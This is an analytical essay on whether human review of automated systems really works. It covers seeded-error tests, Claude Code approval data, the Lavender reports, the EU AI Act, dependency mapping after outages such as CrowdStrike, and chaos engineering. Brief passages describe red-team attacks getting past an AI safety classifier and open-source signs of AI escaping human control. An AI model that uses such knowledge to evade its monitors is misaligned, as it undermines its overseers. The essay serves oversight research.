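A gradual decline is harder to detect. An office that seeds 100 errors a year would miss a fall in the catch rate from 90 to 80 per cent about half the time, using the usual standard of statistical significance. It would need to seed about 200 a year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall.

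The division works only if seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones, and if every override corrects a real error. Data on Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, suggest that the second assumption can fail badly. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users reject 3 per cent of the agent's requests for permission to act, but 39 per cent of the plans it submits for approval. Anthropic suspects that many people approve the requests by reflex. The difference may also arise because most requests are routine and a plan gives a user more to disagree with.

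Most rejections in ordinary use must have reasons other than danger, such as a user wanting the work done differently. When Anthropic tested people with planted dangerous commands, they caught 13.6 per cent. If the 3 per cent of requests that users reject in ordinary use were all dangerous, that catch rate would imply that an absurd 22 per cent of the agent's requests were dangerous.

A falling override rate can mean that the software has improved, the cases have become easier, the reviewers are more tired or the users have become less demanding. Setting a target for the rate makes it less informative, because a reviewer who has to override at least 0.5 per cent of cases can override every two-hundredth one without reading any.

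### Twenty seconds per target

Many systems also record when a reviewer opens and decides each case. Shorter times may come from experience or simpler cases as well as from skimming, so the average is of limited use. The spread is more informative, because an average of two minutes could mean that every case gets two minutes, or that half get ten seconds and the rest nearly four minutes.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, used completion times to remove careless answers from a survey of software developers. People recruited mainly through LinkedIn split into a fast group and a slow group, so the researchers excluded everyone from this channel who had finished in under 13 minutes. This removed 251 of the 461 responses that had passed the earlier checks, including questions designed to catch inattentive people.

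A very short review time can rule out a careful check, but a long one doesn't show that any check took place. Reviewers can easily get around a minimum time by leaving the case open while they do something else. Extra time also doesn't help if the screen lacks the necessary information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports about agents and users' files, found that uninformative approval requests played a part in 31 of them. It gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, and the user can't learn what that is from the command, however long they look at it.

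A well-known example of very short human review comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported on Lavender, software that unnamed intelligence sources said marked people as suspected militants. Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024) summarises a passage in which one source said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

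According to Ynetnews, unnamed sources told reporters that the army approved extensive use of Lavender after a random sample suggested it was right 90 per cent of the time. The sources said it had marked 37,000 people. If both figures were right, about 3,700 people were marked wrongly, and checking each target's sex would have cleared only the women among them.

The Israeli army disputes this account. It told the Guardian that it uses no AI system to identify terrorists, and that the supposed system is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. It also said the expected military advantage and harm to civilians are assessed individually.

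Elliott (2024) points out in *Expedient or Reckless?* that the army did not explicitly deny the 20-second figure. Elliott suggests that the army may be describing how the process should work, while the sources describe how it worked in practice. This is plausible, but the figure still rests on anonymous testimony. If the army's computers recorded when analysts opened and approved each file, those logs could show how long the reviews took, though not what the analysts looked at.

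### When software gives the approval

Users of coding agents can often switch off requests for permission, and the share of work that goes ahead without them is easy to record. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, analysed how this share changed as people gained experience with Claude Code. New users approved all actions automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.)

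Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise. People who approve each action seldom need to interrupt the agent because they can refuse a bad action before it happens, while those who let it run have to watch it and step in when needed. Fewer approvals therefore don't necessarily mean less oversight.

The figures fit this explanation but don't establish it, because they compare accounts with different amounts of experience, and people who keep using a coding agent may differ from those who give up. The reasons people interrupt also matter. Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked. A user can notice all of these by following the work in general and still miss one dangerous command in an otherwise sensible job.

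Reviewers can also intervene less while the system's work improves. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The drop in interventions is reassuring only because Anthropic measured the success rate separately.

People's care also varies with what they are checking. Wu and colleagues surveyed a non-representative sample of 203 developers. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. An agent can delete data or read a password without leaving any trace in the finished code, so code review can miss these actions. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without looking closely more often than other developers did.

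Some tools use people's past approvals to decide what to allow in future. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey, warns that people may repeatedly approve actions out of habit, fatigue or deadline pressure, and that a developer of such a tool might mistake this for trust.

A supplier can also suddenly change the share of approvals that are automatic. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. In this mode, a classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and risky, handles most approvals. A company that tracked its staff's automatic approvals would have seen a jump that month even if nobody had become less attentive. Before the change, a quarter of interactive sessions already started in a mode that skips permission requests. The override rate leaves out these sessions because they produce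 no requests for people to approve or reject.

### Comparing two reviewers

An office can give the same cases to two reviewers, who answer independently, and record how often they agree. The raw agreement rate is almost useless when rejections are rare. Two reviewers who each reject 0.5 per cent of cases at random, without reading them, will agree on 99 per cent of cases. Statisticians therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which is zero for these two reviewers. It is calculated as (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

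The overlap between their rejections is more useful. In the first welfare office, two careful reviewers would reject the same 50 cases. In the second, each would find 50 of the 500 errors, but they would have only about five in common. Multiplying the two reviewers' rejection counts and dividing by the overlap gives an estimate of the total errors, just as biologists estimate fish populations by catching, marking and releasing fish. The estimate is 50 errors for the first office and 50 × 50 / 5 = 500 for the second. The offices could tell their situations apart this way without seeding anything, although the second estimate is rough, since an overlap of three would suggest 833 errors and an overlap of eight would suggest 313.

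This calculation works if the two reviewers miss different errors. Suppose 50 of the second office's errors are obvious and the other 450 can't be detected from the file. Both reviewers then reject the same 50, and the calculation gives a total of 50 errors instead of 500. Reviewers who see the same software recommendation before deciding are also likely to miss the same errors. Talking to each other can distort the estimate too, and reviewers have a reason to do so if their manager rewards agreement.

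### False bombs in real bags

Airports have long used seeded errors. A screener who looks at X-ray images of luggage may never see a real bomb in a whole career, so an airport cannot learn from ordinary work whether its screeners would notice one. Software therefore inserts prerecorded images of weapons and bombs into the images of real bags. Screeners who raise the alarm then see a message that the threat was artificial, and those who let the bag through see a message that they missed it. Many airports use this method, called threat image projection, to measure screeners' performance, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues.

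The projections also give screeners practice at finding things they would otherwise rarely see. In an experiment with simulated surveillance cameras, described in FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013), people missed about 45 per cent of threats when only two appeared in two hours. When 25 appeared in the same time, they missed 25 per cent. Most of the threats they missed were blatant, such as someone brandishing a knife. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of searches from a smartphone game about airport security and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items, partly because people who rarely find anything become more willing to answer "nothing there".

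This makes software that is nearly always right difficult to review, even for people who are rested and well trained. It also means that seeding errors changes the reviewers' performance, which it is meant to measure. One hundred seeded errors would triple the number of errors in the first welfare office, from 50 to 150, and the reviewers might become more alert because they found errors more often. If the office seeds errors all year, that alertness is a real benefit. If it seeds them only in the week before an audit, the result will probably overstate how well reviewers perform in the other 51 weeks. An office could check for this by comparing how often reviewers catch an error after a long stretch without one and how often they catch an error that soon follows another.

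Seeded errors can also be too easy. Some projected threats at airports look artificial, and screeners find a threat more easily when it looks out of place among the other things in the bag. An organisation that wants a good score can choose obvious errors, and reviewers may learn to recognise the test cases or warn each other about them. The false-alarm rate matters as well as the catch rate, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. One screener may also see too few projected threats to give a reliable individual score.

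Anthropic ran a large seeding experiment to test how people review permission requests. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and told them that it was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. At some point in each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, and its rate did not fall in long sessions.

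Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. But the testers were not risking their own code, and developers might take more care with a real project. Anthropic was also arguing for a change to its own product. Still, the low stakes do not easily explain the fall during sessions, because they were just as low at the start.

The result supports using software to review routine actions, although one must then check whether the classifier is reviewing them properly. Researchers can test this with seeded errors too. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, tried synthetic attacks on auto mode, and Anthropic used the results to reduce the share that got through from 12 to 7 per cent. Many users rely on the same classifier, so an attack that gets past it for one user may work on many others. Anthropic still recommends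 that people review high-stakes changes to systems in live use, but those people will now get less practice at reviewing.

Seeding requires someone to know what an error looks like, and no change to the design removes this limit. The officials who ran Robodebt believed, or at least maintained, that averaging a year's income was an acceptable way to calculate a debt. If they had seeded letters with wrong names or misplaced decimal points, their staff might have caught every one while approving thousands of false debts.

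### What the AI Act requires

The main European rule on human oversight, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, includes none of these measures. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do and notice when it behaves unexpectedly. Under the other four requirements, whose wording the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, they must be able to stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

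These requirements cover noticing problems, understanding the system and stopping it, but not carrying on without it. For some systems that identify people by biometric data, such as their faces, the article also bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The text reproduced by DATUREX allows exceptions for police, migration, border control and asylum.

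The EU's 2026 amendments postponed these rules to December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in an annex to the AI Act. For AI built into regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law, but by October only one standard had appeared, on quality management. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the changes largely cosmetic and argues that they mainly gave the EU more time.

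The time could be used to decide what counts as evidence. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's duty to enable awareness of automation bias is hard to enforce, and that its focus on developers neglects other causes of the bias, including the setting in which people work. A bank can show an inspector that every analyst attended a course on automation bias, but the inspector would learn more from seeing what share of deliberately planted errors the analysts caught and how the bank chose those errors.

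In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green made the more basic objection that people mostly cannot do what such rules expect of them, and that the rules can therefore legitimise faulty systems. An agency whose software makes too many mistakes can answer its critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. The software stays in use, and the official gets the blame when something goes wrong. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they could rely on it.

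Gaube and colleagues are more hopeful about oversight, but they cite Green's point that it may sometimes be beyond human ability, and they warn that a poor arrangement can create an illusion of control. Green's objection is strongest where nobody has tested the reviewers, and Anthropic's 13.6 per cent gives it some support outside government. But the objection is to taking oversight on trust, so an agency whose reviewers caught 95 of 100 realistic seeded errors would have a good answer to it. If they caught only ten, the agency would have to improve the software, stop using it or find another kind of check.

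### What outsiders can observe

Nearly all of these figures belong to organisations that employ the reviewers or sell the software. *Signals in the Noise* examines how much independent monitors could learn from open sources, information anyone can lawfully obtain. Based on 14 expert interviews and a review of research, it lists 12 kinds of trace that an AI system outside human control might leave. It rates users' published conversations with AI systems as easy to collect and highly informative, and procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings as equally easy to collect but less informative.

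The paper recommends that monitors also watch how people respond to an agent, because operators tend to review a useful agent less and less critically. Most of the 12 traces, however, concern the agent's own behaviour or the computers it runs on. Published conversations could help a little, since they may show whether a user questions an agent's work or accepts everything, but people who publish their conversations are hardly typical.

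Outsiders can sometimes work out whether careful review was possible if they know the number of decisions and the number of reviewers. Elliott tried this for the first days of the war in Gaza, when the Israeli air force announced strikes on 3,600 targets in 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Elliott guessed that about ten military lawyers were on duty at a time and found it implausible that they could have reviewed so many targets diligently.

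Ten lawyers would have had about 17 minutes per target. That is short for a decision about people's lives, but about 50 times as long as the 20 seconds that press reports gave for intelligence staff. A former military lawyer objected in a comment under the article that lawyers don't have to review every target. The estimate therefore depends on a guess about the number of lawyers and an assumption about which targets they had to review, and it cannot confirm the 20-second figure.

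The same arithmetic would have given stronger evidence in the case of Robodebt, which replaced about 20,000 manual checks a year with up to 20,000 letters a week. Anyone who knew both figures could have concluded that officers were no longer checking each case as before, unless the department had hired about 50 times as many officers.

*Signals in the Noise* concedes that open sources cannot reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because companies hold much of the best evidence. Its methods are also untested on real cases. It recommends arrangements for sharing data with independent monitors, funded from outside the AI industry. Ordinary public agencies could take a smaller but useful step by publishing how many decisions their software makes, how many people review them and for how long, and how many deliberately planted errors those people catch. These figures would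 not reveal anything about an individual claimant.

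## How can hidden dependence be mapped before a failure?

An organisation can test a system's reviewers with seeded errors only if it knows that it relies on the system. A German bank that had never listed PayPal's fraud filter among its dependencies could hardly have planned for the filter to fail, however attentive its own analysts were. Organisations have to search deliberately to find such dependence in advance.

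### Starting from the function

Bowker calls such a search "infrastructural inversion", a term from *Science on the Run* (1994), his history of the oil-services company Schlumberger. It means studying what is normally in the background of an activity, such as its forms, standards, cables and suppliers. Some professions do this as part of their daily work. In *A Vast Machine* (2010), the historian Paul Edwards describes how climate scientists constantly re-examine the origins of their data. If a town's recorded temperatures drop by half a degree in a year, the town may have got colder, or somebody may have moved the thermometer from a roof to a field. Researchers have to check the weather station's old records to find out.

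An organisation can apply the same idea to something it must deliver, such as benefit payments every Thursday. It lists what the payments depend on, then what each of those things depends on, and so on. For each item, it also records who would notice a failure, how long the payments could wait, and what could replace the item. The Blackett review of satellite timing examined similar questions for whole sectors.

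Which dependencies an organization finds depends on where it starts looking. A bank that starts from its contracts will find PayPal and probably stop there, but a bank that starts by asking what keeps fraudulent debits out will find PayPal's filter.

Such a search can also grow without end. If every item depends on five others, the fourth level has 625 items. A sensible rule is to follow only branches whose failure would stop the payments for longer than is acceptable.

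### The year 2000 inventory

The largest search of this kind took place before 1 January 2000. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so a program could treat 00 as 1900. A program that subtracted 35 from 00 to find the age in 2000 of someone born in 1935 would get −35 instead of 65.

Many organisations preparing for the year 2000 date problem had no complete list of their software. In 1997 the General Accounting Office, which audits the American government for Congress, published a guide that divided the preparation into awareness, assessment, renovation, validation and implementation. During assessment, an agency listed its systems and their links to other organisations' systems, and decided which ones were essential to its main work. The federal government identified more than 6,000 "mission-critical" systems and spent over $8 billion. The Commerce Department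 estimated the cost to the whole United States at about $100 billion.

Organisations also wrote to their suppliers, who often gave guarded answers for fear of lawsuits. Congress therefore passed a law in October 1998 that gave companies some legal protection for statements about their readiness. A bank that asks a software company today which AI model its product uses may get equally guarded answers.

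Some of the faults were real and appeared early. Produce Palace, a grocer in Michigan, sued the supplier of its tills in 1997 because they crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. Fears about the chips inside lifts, pumps and other machines mostly proved unfounded, since many of them did not use the date.

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people have argued ever since about whether the Y2K repairs succeeded or were unnecessary. In *The Y2K Scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin argued that countries and organisations that had done little also had few problems, so for most systems it would have been cheaper to wait and repair whatever failed. Martyn Thomas, who had led Deloitte's work on the problem, argued in the Guardian in 2019 that the danger was real and the repairs had averted it.

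The comparison between countries is weaker than it looks because those that started late could install corrected software that others had already paid for, and many of them relied less on old custom programs. Quiggin's argument is stronger for schools and small firms, which mostly used standard software and could cope with a few hours of disruption.

Waiting for a failure also works only if somebody notices it. In January 2000, a hospital laboratory's computer in Sheffield began to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women, which it used to estimate the risk that their babies had Down's syndrome. Staff did not find the fault until 24 May. By then, more than 150 women had received wrong estimates. Four of them, classified as low-risk, gave birth to babies with the condition. The chance of such unnoticed errors was probably reason enough to check the old programs that calculated pensions, debts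 or medical risks.

### Registers of suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to maintain a register of their contracts for IT services. If a service supports a critical or important function, the firm must also record the service's main subcontractors, how easy the supplier would be to replace, and what would happen if the service stopped.

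These registers are hard to compile. In a 2024 trial with about 1,000 firms, only 6.5 per cent of the registers passed all 116 data-quality checks, although half of the others failed fewer than five.

Authorities use the registers to choose which suppliers to supervise directly. Their first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the data company Bloomberg and several consultancies, but no company known mainly for its AI models.

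Britain makes suppliers do more of the mapping. Under rules in force since January 2025, a company that the Treasury designates as a critical third party has a year to map the people, technology and other suppliers that its services need. This is a good idea, because a cloud company knows far more about its own subcontractors than its customers do. But no supplier had this duty by January 2026, because the Treasury had not yet designated any, and a parliamentary committee complained about the delay.

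In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from major economies, published *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*. The report suggests indicators of how critical an AI service is to its users, how concentrated its suppliers are, and how easily users could switch. It also found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring. They relied on occasional surveys and conversations with firms, and the firms did not always mean the same thing by "AI".

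### Five suppliers, one model

The Herfindahl index, a common measure of concentration, is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares. It ranges from almost zero, for a market with many small suppliers, to one, for a monopoly. It also equals the chance that two customers picked at random, weighted by how much they buy, have the same supplier.

Suppose five companies each sell claims-assessment software to a fifth of a country's insurers. Four built their products on the same AI model, and the other uses a different one. Both models run in the same company's data centres.

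| What one counts | Shares | Index | Equal suppliers that would give this index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Five of 20% | 0.20 | 5 |
| AI models | 80% and 20% | 0.68 | about 1.5 |
| Cloud companies | 100% | 1.00 | 1 |

A fault in one model could affect four insurers out of five, and a cloud outage could affect all of them, but a regulator that looked only at contracts would see a competitive market. An insurer that bought from two of the companies to be safe, choosing them at random, would have a 60 per cent chance of getting the same model twice.

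The index has weaknesses even when one counts the right layer. It leaves out switching time, so an index of 0.68 may be harmless if customers can change models within an hour. It also treats different models as independent, although two models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. It measures a supplier's share of sales or machines, which can be a poor guide to the damage the supplier's failure would do.

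### CrowdStrike and Amazon

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon program, which watches Windows computers for attacks. The update crashed computers by making the program look for a 21st value in a list of 20. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate 8.5 million machines had already crashed. These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but many were in airports, banks and hospitals, so an index based on the number of machines would not have indicated the danger.

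The failure surprised even customers who had set Falcon to stay a version behind the latest one so that others would discover any faults first. This setting applied to the program but not to the frequent updates that defined what it looked for. Many machines had to be repaired by hand, and staff could not start the repair on an encrypted disk without a recovery key. Some organisations kept those keys on servers that had also crashed.

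Other victims had never dealt with CrowdStrike. Most family doctors' practices in England lost access to EMIS, the software that holds their appointments and patient records, and had to use paper. A practice's list of suppliers would have included EMIS, but probably not the security software that EMIS relied on.

The outage at Amazon's cloud business on 20 October 2025 began when automated software deleted the internet addresses of a large database service in northern Virginia. Two copies of the software, which maintains these addresses, were working on them at the same time. A slow copy replaced a new set of addresses with an old one, and the other copy then deleted the old set as out of date. The software could not repair the damage, so engineers had to fix it themselves. The database was back within about three hours, but other services that depended on it took most of the day to recover.

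Snapchat, the messaging app Signal and several British banks had trouble when Amazon's cloud services in Virginia failed. Many customers knew that they used Amazon, but not that they depended on its systems in Virginia. A company could keep its data in Europe and still rely on those systems for some of Amazon's worldwide functions, such as changes to users' access rights. Its supplier register might correctly list Amazon as the supplier and Europe as the location of the data without showing this dependence.

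### A network that flooded itself

A ground stop on 13 November 2026 kept aircraft across the United States from taking off for more than four hours. The fault was in the network, run by the contractor L3Harris, that connects air traffic control centres. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found no sign of a cyberattack, and none of the published explanations involves AI.

People still disagree about the exact cause. Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that L3Harris blames two incompatible types of router and says a recent switch from copper wire to fibre made the problem worse. The manufacturer replies that its router worked as the installer had configured it. PBS News' *Duffy expected to testify in Senate hearing* (2026) attributes the failure to a bad installation. Chappell (2026) reports in *FAA head details causes behind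 November national ground stop* that the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told a House committee that a contractor had accidentally set off the failure while trying to solve a network problem. These accounts may all be partly true, since a bad installation can include installing a router that is incompatible with the others on the network.

In its early findings, the FAA linked the failure to a radio facility in Arkansas, where L3Harris had been installing a new router, and to radar equipment in Texas. About 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds overwhelmed old equipment, and 17 of the 22 centres that guide aircraft between airports became unstable. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked both sites.

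L3Harris presumably had both sites on its lists. But a list of parts does not show how far a fault in one of them can spread, which people can learn only by tracing the connections. The list was still useful afterwards, because the FAA had to locate more than 60 other routers of the same make, on which it then switched off the function that had caused the flood.

The transport secretary, Sean Duffy, told Congress that the department must watch its contractors more closely, according to AP's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* (2026). He had earlier faulted L3Harris for taking too long to find the problem. The FAA also depends on its contractors' monitoring, so a map should include it.

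### AI in power and water systems

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, Carnegie Endowment, 3 December 2026) argues that American power, transport and communications companies are adopting AI faster than they can protect themselves against its risks. It compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet, exposing them to attacks they still struggle with.

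The paper's most useful point for mapping is that the dependence runs both ways. Power companies use AI to manage the grid, and AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications. Suppose a power company relies on a remote AI service to plan how it will restart the grid after a blackout, and the service's data centre has backup fuel for two days. If the restart takes three days, the company loses its planning tool before it has finished. Neither the power company's list of suppliers nor the data centre's would reveal the problem, because each shows only one of the two dependencies.

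Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to displace workers, which would leave people with fewer chances to intervene or change course. They want governments and companies to adopt tested practices for managing risky technology before it becomes too expensive to go back. The argument about cost is sound, but it is a stronger case for protecting fallbacks than for any particular way of finding where they are missing.

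Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, gives more specific advice in the World Economic Forum's *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026). Lee wants companies to document what they use AI for, find out what would happen if a supplier failed, and stay able to work without AI. In one of Lee's scenarios, a slump in the AI industry puts a supplier out of business and its product disappears overnight. Lee also cites Dragos's finding that industrial companies with thorough monitoring contained ransomware attacks in five days on average, compared with 42 days across the industry. Dragos sells such monitoring, and the companies that buy it may be better run in other ways that explain part of the difference.

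Others want a map of the whole country. PCAST, which advises the American president on science and technology, proposed a National Critical Infrastructure Observatory to study where infrastructure is strong and weak. ARI (2026) treats AI infrastructure as its own sector and maps its links with other critical sectors. A national map could reveal shared dependencies that no single company can see, but it would also be a list of targets. Lee reports that a hacking group called KAMACITE spent months mapping the systems that control American infrastructure. Attackers may therefore have maps even if defenders do not, which is a reason to make a national map and guard it well.

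### A warning at 80 per cent

*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), by a research group at the Spanish bank Santander, proposes a number that an organisation could use as a warning before it automates too much of a process. The paper calls the problem "automation debt". Each step may be safe to automate, but together the decisions can leave nobody able to do the work.

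The calculation divides the time spent on automated steps by the total time for all steps. A result of 0.80 or more triggers a warning, unless the law requires a person to take part in at least one step. The paper's example is a loan application with five steps of about equal length, from scanning documents to writing the offer. If the bank automates all five, the result is 1.00, which triggers a warning. If regulation requires a person to supervise the credit assessment, the result is 0.80, but the exemption cancels the warning.

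The calculation needs only a list of steps and times, and it shows something that people will miss if they assess one step at a time, but it has several problems.

The paper gives no data or argument for its threshold of 0.80. If the four automated steps take 10 minutes each and the person takes 10, the figure is 0.80 and triggers a warning. If the person takes 11, the figure drops to 0.78 and the warning disappears, although the bank depends on its software just as much. The figure also depends on how recent the recorded times are. If software cuts each automated step from 10 minutes to one and the bank updates its records, the figure falls from 0.80 to 0.29.

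The exemption is harder to defend. A bank that keeps an underwriter by choice gets a warning, but it would get none if a regulation required the underwriter to do the same work. One legally required minute in a 100-minute process is enough to qualify for the exemption. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues reason that a legal requirement guarantees a point at which people can recover control. It does guarantee that a person will be there, but that person may approve everything in seconds, as critics of such requirements expect.

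The formula also counts a step as automated only if no person supervises it. A step that AI performs under a person's supervision is "hybrid" in the paper's terms, so a process of five hybrid steps would score zero even though AI did all the work. Oversight is most likely to be nominal in hybrid steps.

Most importantly, the number measures use rather than dependence. A bank whose staff practised the manual method every month would get the same score as one whose staff never did, yet the paper describes the number as showing how much of a process an organisation can no longer run by hand. Elsewhere, the protocol includes a question about whether a manual backup exists, but the answer changes a role's resilience score by only 0.10 on a scale from zero to one, and nobody has to say when staff last used the backup.

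Rodríguez Arias and colleagues acknowledge that they set their numbers by agreement within the laboratory and have no validation results yet. Until those results are available, an organisation could use the density figure to decide which processes to examine first. It should drop the exemption, count hybrid steps separately, and keep the times from before the automation.

### What a map leaves out

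Any inventory misses AI use that nobody has declared. An employee may summarise case files with a chatbot on a private account, or a supplier may add an AI feature in a routine update, and neither creates a new contract. An organisation can estimate how many tools it has missed by comparing two lists made from different sources. Suppose purchasing records show 80 AI tools, network traffic shows 60, and 48 appear on both lists. The overlap calculation for two reviewers gives an estimate of 100 tools in all (80 × 60 / 48), eight more than the two lists contain together. The true number will be higher if some tools are likely to be missing from both lists, as a feature inside a supplier's own product would be.

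Registers also describe contracts better than functions. DORA requires firms to link the two, but each firm judges which functions are critical, and the full questions about subcontractors and replacement apply only to those. Before July 2024, a firm could easily have treated Falcon as a protective extra because its business would run without it. The business stopped because Falcon's failure took down the computers. Asking what a system could stop is therefore more useful than asking whether the firm needs it. Knight Capital's description of its own controls had a simpler gap, since it left out a major trading group.

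Maps go out of date as well. European authorities collect the registers once a year, so if a supplier changes its AI model every three months, the registers will record only one model in four. L3Harris had moved more than 70 per cent of the FAA's network from copper to fibre by November 2026, and during such a move the connections change from week to week. More frequent surveys would help a little, but it is probably cheaper to add a clause to each contract requiring the supplier to announce a change of model, cloud company or data centre before making it. The organisation can then recheck only the affected part of the map.

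Some entries may already be wrong when they are written. A manager who writes "staff can process claims by hand" may believe it, just as the accounting firm's managers presumably believed their staff could manage without the depreciation program before they withdrew it.

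## What do planned outages and drills reveal?

A planned outage briefly turns off a system, with a way to switch it back on, to test whether people can work without it. Until someone has watched staff try to process claims without the software, for example, a manager can only guess that they are able to. An outage can reveal dependence that a questionnaire would miss, because people cannot report a dependency they don't know about or the loss of a skill they think they still have.

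### Chubby was too reliable

When many computers share a job, they have to agree on which one is in charge. Google's computers could do this through Chubby, a lock service that grants a lock to only one computer at a time. Google kept copies of the worldwide version in different regions, so it hardly ever failed.

Other teams at Google came to assume that Chubby's worldwide service would never fail. They wrote programs that could not work without it, and nothing happened to show them the risk. When the service did fail, their programs failed too, and the public often noticed.

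Chubby's engineers aim to meet their quarterly availability target without greatly exceeding it. If real failures in a quarter have not used up the permitted downtime, they switch Chubby off themselves. A target of 99.99 per cent, for instance, permits about 13 minutes of downtime in a 90-day quarter, so after a real failure of three minutes, the engineers could switch the service off for about ten. A team that has recently added an unsafe dependence on Chubby then learns of it within a few months, while the programmer probably still remembers the code.

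*Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of Google's handbook for engineers, explains that users build on the service they actually get, whatever the supplier has promised. It suggests some measures milder than a planned outage, such as slowing some requests down or designing a system so that it is no faster when few people are using it.

Planned outages break up the long quiet periods that make a fallback seem like a waste of money. But Google owned both Chubby and the programs that relied on it, so it could accept the disruption and order the repairs. A cloud company that cut off paying customers every quarter would probably lose some of them, though customers could learn the same thing by blocking their own access for ten minutes. A short outage also fails to reveal dependence in programs that can wait until it ends, such as a monthly payroll program tested on any day but payday.

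### Fault injection at Netflix

Planned outages correct users' expectations of a service. Engineers also cause faults to test whether a system can cope with them, a practice called fault injection. Netflix's best-known tool for this, Chaos Monkey, shuts down some randomly chosen virtual machines that run the company's video service. Programmers who know this will happen have a strong reason to write software that survives it. *Chaos Engineering* (2017), by engineers at Netflix, reports similar practices at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Facebook.

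*Observability and Chaos Engineering on System Calls for Containerized Applications in Docker* (2019) describes how such an experiment works. Engineers first write down what normal operation looks like and predict how a fault will change it. They then cause a realistic fault in the live system. They try to limit the harm to users, called the "blast radius", and automate the experiment so they can keep repeating it. Repetition matters at Netflix because its engineers change the live system hundreds of times a day, so last month's result may no longer hold.

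*A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (Basiri, Blohowiak et al., 2017) describes a Netflix system that tests whether people can still watch films after a "non-critical" service has failed. For example, a viewer should be able to start a film without personal recommendations if the screen can show a standard list instead. Engineers could make the recommendations fail for one viewer in 100, then count how many of these viewers start a film and how many do in an equally large group that still has recommendations. If fewer do without recommendations, the service was more critical than its label suggested. Under DORA, a bank decides for itself which functions are critical, and the rules don't require anyone to test that judgement by switching something off.

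Netflix can count within seconds how many people have started a film, but a welfare office can't count its correct decisions that quickly. The office's fallback also consists largely of people, and Chaos Monkey does not test people.

### Jamming a ship's GPS

From 31 March to 4 April 2008, the General Lighthouse Authorities, which look after navigation aids around Britain and Ireland, jammed GPS off Flamborough Head in Yorkshire with help from a government defence laboratory. Their ship *Pole Star*, whose crew was part of the test, sailed back and forth through the beam of a jammer of about 1.5 watts, less than many night lights use. NESA's *Maritime Jamming Trial Shows GPS Vulnerabilities* (2009) reprints the official summary of the trial.

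*The Potential Effects of GPS Jamming on Marine Navigation* (General Lighthouse Authorities, 2013) reports that GPS at one point placed a ship inland, 22 kilometres from its true position, and gave some speeds above 100 knots. A crew would be unlikely to believe either figure, but an error of a few hundred metres could look plausible and still put the ship on the rocks.

Other equipment failed along with the position display. *Pole Star*'s automatic identification system (AIS), which exchanges positions with other ships, raised an alarm and could no longer give ranges or bearings. As the Blackett review noted, the gyrocompass and radar gave warnings too, because both used GPS data. This was more surprising, since a gyrocompass finds north from the Earth's rotation and a radar sends out its own signals. Both are among the instruments a crew would turn to if GPS failed, so the main system and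 its fallback both depended on GPS.

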